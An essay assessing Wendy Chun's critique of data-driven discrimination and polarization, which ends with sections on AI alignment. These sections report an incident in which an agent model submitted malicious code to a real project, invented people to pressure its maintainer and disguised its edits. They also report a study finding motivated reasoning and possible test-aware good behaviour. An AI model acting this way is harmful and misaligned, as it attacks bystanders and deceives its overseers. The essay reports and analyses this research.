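A platform can sort people only if they reveal something distinctive. Chun connects this to the ideal of authenticity, which she describes as pressure to make outward behaviour match the hidden self. In the Cogut Institute for the Humanities' *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, she gives the example of workplaces that expect employees to share a secret or turn up in pyjamas. She calls this a "constant call to transgress in order to make you more predictable".

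A liking for Harry Potter reveals little about a person because so many people share it, while a liking for the odd comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* puts a person in a smaller group. Advertisers can then look for whatever provokes that group. According to *Discriminating Data*, recommender systems treat what people do as more truthful than what they deliberately say, and treat people as most predictable when they are agitated. The systems also count deliberate joint action, such as a campaign to raise a film's rating, as cheating.

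The first part of this is convincing, since unusual choices do separate people better than common ones. The link to predictability is weaker. Programmers competing for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, found it notoriously hard to predict who would like *Napoleon Dynamite*. Prediction also doesn't depend on people revealing their true selves, since someone who plays the same part online every day is as easy to predict as someone who is sincere.

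Chun's fourth concept, recognition, has a technical and a political meaning. Facial recognition matches a face to a person or type, and she stresses that programs must first learn to tell types apart, as Fisher's discriminant analysis does. The politics of recognition seeks acknowledgement for group identities, and critics in the 1990s worried that it was displacing efforts to redistribute wealth. Chun thinks the reactionary right has since taken over this politics. Members of dominant groups come to see themselves as belonging to small, despised subcultures, and political organisers then unite these subcultures against a common enemy. Her examples include incels, men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners and claim this failure as a stigma.

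Chun calls the process "reverse hegemony". In ordinary hegemony, minorities form a majority by accepting a dominant view of the world, whereas in reverse hegemony, angry minorities form one because they all oppose the mainstream. In the interview with Solomun, she gives the example of Covid-19 denial, which she describes as strung together from existing groups of conspiracy theorists, climate change deniers and people who distrusted the government.

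Overlapping membership does not show that anyone linked the groups, because a person who distrusts the government may well reach all these views alone. Chun gives better evidence in *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, where she recounts ProPublica's 2017 test of Facebook's advertising tools. When the reporters chose "Jew hater" as a target audience, the software suggested adding "Second Amendment" and a phrase about burning Jews to enlarge it. The platform did join separate groups in this case, although the test doesn't show whether such audiences ever add up to a majority. Beer, in *Book Review* (2021), asks whether reverse hegemony results from the data systems Chun describes or helps them work. The Facebook case suggests that it can result from them.

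### Is polarization the goal?

Chun told Solomun that on commercial platforms "polarization is a technical goal not an error". She compares users to iron filings near a magnet, which repel one another but stick together because they are attracted to the opposite pole. She says people in online groups are likewise held together by what they hate.

The statement combines several claims. Platforms certainly aim to group users by interest, because advertisers pay for it. By Chun's own account, though, they do this to show people things they will click on. In the 60/40 example, the system removes B without any instruction to divide people. Polarization, meaning growing hostility between groups, would then be a side effect of the goal. That does not excuse a company that learns of the effect and keeps the system. Chun mentions former Facebook employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the feed became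 more toxic after the company prioritized friends and family.

We also need to know whether sorted feeds make people more hostile. *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test, an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 American election. For three months, the researchers reduced what some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures, including dislike of the other party and extremity of views. The researchers could rule out effects much larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

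In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed 806 Twitter users posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them, alongside the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 46 per cent of those chosen by the algorithm expressed hostility to an opposing group, against 38 per cent of the latest posts. The users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose, so the algorithm is poorly described as giving people what they want.

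Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested how such hostility affects readers in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election campaign and used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in their feeds for ten days. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt about two points colder.

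In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch significantly affected users' dislike of the other party.

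These results fit Chun's account of anger better than her account of similarity. Showing people less hostility made a small difference, but reducing the number of like-minded sources they saw had no measurable effect. The X experiment also shows that a feed can shift opinions without making the two sides dislike each other more. The three experiments that altered people's feeds covered a small share of users for three months at most, while everyone around them carried on as before. We cannot infer from them what fifteen years of such feeds did to a whole country, which is largely what Chun's claim is about.

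### Good difference, bad difference and conflict

Galloway asks how to tell good difference from bad, a question that applies to groups as well as to data. He calls the book a moral tale because everything in it depends on the answer, but Chun gives no clear one. He adds that companies and the right have already adopted the language of rebellion and difference, so simply praising difference cannot be the answer.

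The best reply is in the coda of *Discriminating Data*, where Chun writes that "we need to start from conflict—rather than run away from it". Acknowledging conflict, she says, means looking for ways to repair relations without amplifying the quarrel. This suggests that difference is good when people who disagree stay in contact and can still settle things between them, and bad when it gives each group a reason to avoid the other. The shared laundries at Addison Terrace would meet this standard, since residents quarrelled over them and also made friends there, but an incel forum would not.

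The test works poorly for groups that separate for good reasons. Chun speaks warmly of the Black users who made the early internet a place for cultural and political community, and a rule requiring constant contact with outsiders would count against them. She does distinguish community from homophily, telling Solomun that community takes effort and shared institutions. To answer Galloway fully, she would also have to address power, such as whether a group is protecting itself from exclusion or excluding others.

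Her Digital Democracies Institute has tried to measure part of the distinction. In *Dimensions of Online Conflict*, Canute, Jin and colleagues (2023), with Chun as a co-author, separate agonism, in which opponents argue but accept each other's right to take part, from hateful antagonism. They collected Twitter conversations on controversial topics and labelled about 4,000 of them for the source of the conflict, its target and the rhetorical tactics people used. They then trained models to detect conflict. Contextual information, such as the number of participants and the structure of the exchange, improved the models' performance and made them more reliable when the topic changed.

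Context matters because, as Chun told the Cogut Institute for the Humanities, automatic filters regularly mistake Black English for abuse and censor people who are talking about racism. She would prefer tools that show how often others have used a phrase and how people have answered it, so that users can reply instead of waiting for a platform to delete it. The institute's models still learn from labels that people assigned, so they can inherit the labellers' idea of what counts as hateful. The models can't show whether a feed that favoured agonism would make its users less hostile. An experiment like the one by Piccardi and colleagues could test this by moving constructive arguments up instead of moving hostile posts down.

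## What the argument means for AI risk and alignment

Most of Chun's examples, such as police lists and hostile feeds, concern systems already in use. In the introduction to *Discriminating Data*, she also discusses the fear that AI will one day end human freedom or humanity. She explains this fear through slavery and inequality, and does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

### Why Chun thinks people fear AI

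In *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, Chun starts with how companies sell AI. They offer recommendation engines as concierges, self-driving cars as chauffeurs and voice assistants as affordable domestic servants. Engineers have long called some circuits "master" and others "slave", and Alan Turing jokingly called the servicewomen who operated the computers at Bletchley Park "slaves". Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rebel and announce that the era of man is over.

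Chun draws on the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that a master's life and identity depend on what the slave does. The more complete the mastery looks, the greater the dependence. She thinks this explains why the people closest to technology are the most afraid of it. One of her examples is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who needed software to communicate. He praised how well it predicted his next words and warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

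Chun concludes that people fear the "singularity" because they treat technologies as slaves. The idea of the singularity goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who predicted a technological turning point after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. She adds that society is so unequal that people find it easier to imagine the end of humanity than the end of injustice or capitalism. She proposes learning from the people who fought for freedom instead of planning an escape, since the sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that slaves, not masters, first made freedom a value.

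The history of the metaphors is convincing, but the causal claim is less so. People depend completely on electricity grids and don't expect them to revolt. AI is different because it can choose its own steps towards a goal, and a society with no memory of slavery might worry about that too. Chun also groups several fears together, counting the Google programmers who opposed Project Maven, a bid to develop AI for American military drones, among those who feared an AI apocalypse. But a programmer who won't work on drones may well fear what an army could do with a perfectly obedient machine.

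Even if Chun is right about where the fear comes from, the danger could still be real, just as correlation can be a sound method although eugenicists developed it. Hawking based his warning on the claim that AI could redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution limits humans. Whether that claim is true does not depend on how he felt about his own software. Chun's use of Hegel even partly supports the fear, because Hegel's master really does depend on the slave, and if people come to depend on machines they cannot control, they have a reason to be afraid.

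### The July 2026 incident

Safety researchers can also point to things AI systems have done. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

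In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, but that rate is a poor guide to how often such behavior happens elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub that later agents found and used. The institute had also given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This error can't fully explain the behavior, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the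 instructions they needed.

UK AISI concluded that the agent attacked a bystander to complete the task it had been set, which is little like the slave revolt in which Čapek's robots rise against their masters. The case for worrying about such agents therefore doesn't require a machine that resents its owner, and Chun's history of that image doesn't weaken it. Her history may still be useful to safety researchers, because anyone who expects danger to look like rebellion could overlook an agent that is trying too hard to finish its work.

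The incident shows that a current model can deceive and attack strangers without anyone telling it to. Such behavior also happens outside tests. Anthropic (2026) recounts how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib to change his mind after he rejected its code. Both cases fall far short of the end of humanity. To argue from them to that outcome, a safety researcher needs further premises about how capable future systems will be and whether people will still be able to stop them. Chun's argument can't settle those premises either. It can explain why so many stories about AI end in an uprising, and perhaps why such stories get more attention than a police list in Chicago, although she would need to compare the coverage to show that.

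### Technofascism and "ethical AI"

Since 2025 Chun has focused more on the people who own and promote the technology. In May of that year she published "Our Cruel Crude Techne?" on the blog of the journal *Critical Inquiry*. The essay opens with examples of present-day cruelty, including best-selling books that warn Christians against "toxic empathy" towards immigrant families. Chun writes that, put most provocatively, "we've moved from a moment of masochism to one of sadism".

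That September she gave a keynote at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), an arts centre in Berlin. HKW's announcement, *Technofascism*, links technology companies to the return of fascism through feeds that create angry groups, dreams of replacing almost all workers with AI, and open calls to destroy democratic systems. According to the announcement, today's technofascists, unlike earlier fascists, want to separate themselves and flee a dying planet rather than build mass movements.

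The idea of escape was already in *Discriminating Data*. *The Sovereign Individual*, the 1990s book that promised colour-blind anonymity online, also predicted that a top 5 per cent would gain massively at the expense of everyone else. Chun wrote that many Silicon Valley business plans aim to bring reality closer to that book's predictions. The Berlin announcement leaves open how far technical systems drive fascism rather than merely serve people who already want it.

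This matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend or in accord with human values. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an aligned model as one that reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A model could do both while its owner uses it to watch the poor or break a union, so someone who shares Chun's worries would ask whose intentions the model follows. This question and the two tests of her ideas below are inferences from her work. Neither the introduction to her book nor the announcements of her recent lectures states a position on technical alignment research.

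Chun's lectures, which are versions of the same talk, do criticise the related idea of "ethical AI". The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the June 2025 talk, *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory*, calls "ethical AI" an "increasingly bankrupt and problematic formulation" that outsources ethics to the humanities. VCU Libraries' *Humanities and AI* adds that the label treats the humanities as inherently ethical and reduces them to Mill, Kant, Bentham and Aristotle. Leuphana University's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory*, for the July 2026 version, is the most direct, objecting that the usual approach "presumes that ethics is something that we add to AI to make it better".

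Amazon's hiring tool illustrates what can go wrong when ethics is added late. The decisive choice was to treat recruiters' past decisions as correct, and an ethicist who arrived later could only have tried to repair the results. Still, somebody has to set limits on a system eventually, and it isn't obvious from the objection what developers should do differently.

Chun proposes that the humanities can help explain how language models work. According to the Copenhagen announcement, critical theory and language processing share the idea "that value stems from difference". This idea is usually credited to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, and it means that a word's meaning depends on the other words in its language. For example, French uses *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" and *mouton* differ in value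 even when they refer to the same animal.

Language models represent words in a similar way, as lists of numbers that have no meaning individually. All the information is in the relations between the words. Suppose a very small model gives "cat" the numbers (2, 1) and "dog" the numbers (1, 2). Engineers often measure how alike two words are by the cosine of the angle between them, here (2×1 + 1×2) / 5 = 0.8. If we rotate the whole map of words by 90 degrees, the numbers become (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), but the cosine is still 0.8.

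So the resemblance is real, and it makes sense that Leuphana University advertises a talk about language models as a "posthuman writing technology". It is less clear what engineers would gain from the comparison. Knowing that meaning is relational does not help anyone predict whether a model will attack a software maintainer. According to the announcements, the comparison will explain the limitations of existing models, but the announcements don't include that explanation.

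### Does alignment training make a model blind to race?

Chun's hopeful ignorance is the belief that a system that ignores race will be fair. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this belief in *Aligned but Blind*, comparing the base version of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B with the version that had gone through alignment training. Some of their 9,232 prompts were explicit and asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Others were implicit and asked the model to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would reject nearly all the explicit statements and, in the implicit prompts, pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

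| Model and type of prompt | Responses biased against "black" | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, explicit | 49.6% | 0% |
| Aligned, explicit | 8.1% | 0% |
| Base, implicit | 64.1% | 50% |
| Aligned, implicit | 91.4% | 50% |
| Aligned, implicit, words marked as colours | 93.6% | 50% |
| Aligned, implicit, names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% | 50% |

Alignment training nearly removed the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. To find out why, the researchers took a smaller version of the model and copied its internal activity for "black" and "white" during the word-pairing task into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned model leaned towards colour, while the base model was almost evenly split. Sun and colleagues infer that the safety training takes effect only when the model represents a prompt as being about race.

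They then made the smaller model more aware of race by training its early layers on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 42.3 per cent, and explicit bias from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. When they trained the late layers or all the layers in the same way, the model failed to give a definite answer about 17 per cent of the time.

The rise in measured bias when the model stopped registering race looks like better evidence for Chun's word "amplifies" than anything from Chicago, but it may not show that the model would treat Black people badly. If the aligned model interprets "black" as a colour, it may be repeating the colour's old association with evil and guilt. The researchers count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, which is a reasonable way to judge offence but a weak way to predict discrimination.

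The result for names is the most awkward for Chun. A name is a proxy for race, much like a postcode, so by her argument the bias should return through it, but the aligned model gave the bad words to the Black names less than half the time. Names like DeShawn are an obvious clue, however, and subtler proxies may escape the safety training. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 article in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and others, which found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. That is closer to what Chun describes, because a dialect can reveal a speaker's race without anyone mentioning it.

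The experiment shows that a model can do well on direct questions about race and badly on an indirect test, so direct questions alone can miss racial bias. It covers only one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words, so it can't show that alignment training hides racial bias in general.

### Can developers add ethics afterwards?

Developers of language models literally add ethics afterwards. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Chun's criticism is mainly about how universities and companies divide the work, but it also suggests that the added training should work poorly in situations unlike the ones it covered.

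The follow-up to the AISI incident offers a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

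After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 edits. Only a direct order, in an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", made a large difference. It worked far better than evidence that somebody would get hurt, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

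Five other models also often attacked after answering correctly, though the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded that the maintainer must also be an AI, although a human using such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finished tasks, but they had no access to the details of the training.

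If the researchers are right, Chun's objection has some force. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks also teaches it what matters, although developers probably wouldn't call this ethical training. Separate lessons about harm then have to compete with what the model has learned from those rewards. But this is equally an argument for better lessons, and the differences between models suggest that better lessons may be possible. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The GPT models are from OpenAI and the others are from Anthropic.

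| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
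| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles and might attack if the attack were easier. The drop from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 is more encouraging. If the newer model were really better behaved, the drop would count against the idea that added ethics can't work.

The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise the challenge as a test of alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models have learned to leave strangers alone or only to behave well when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's results may instead overstate how often it would attack targets it took to be real, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results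 from its tools were fabricated. To find out, testers would need challenges that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work.
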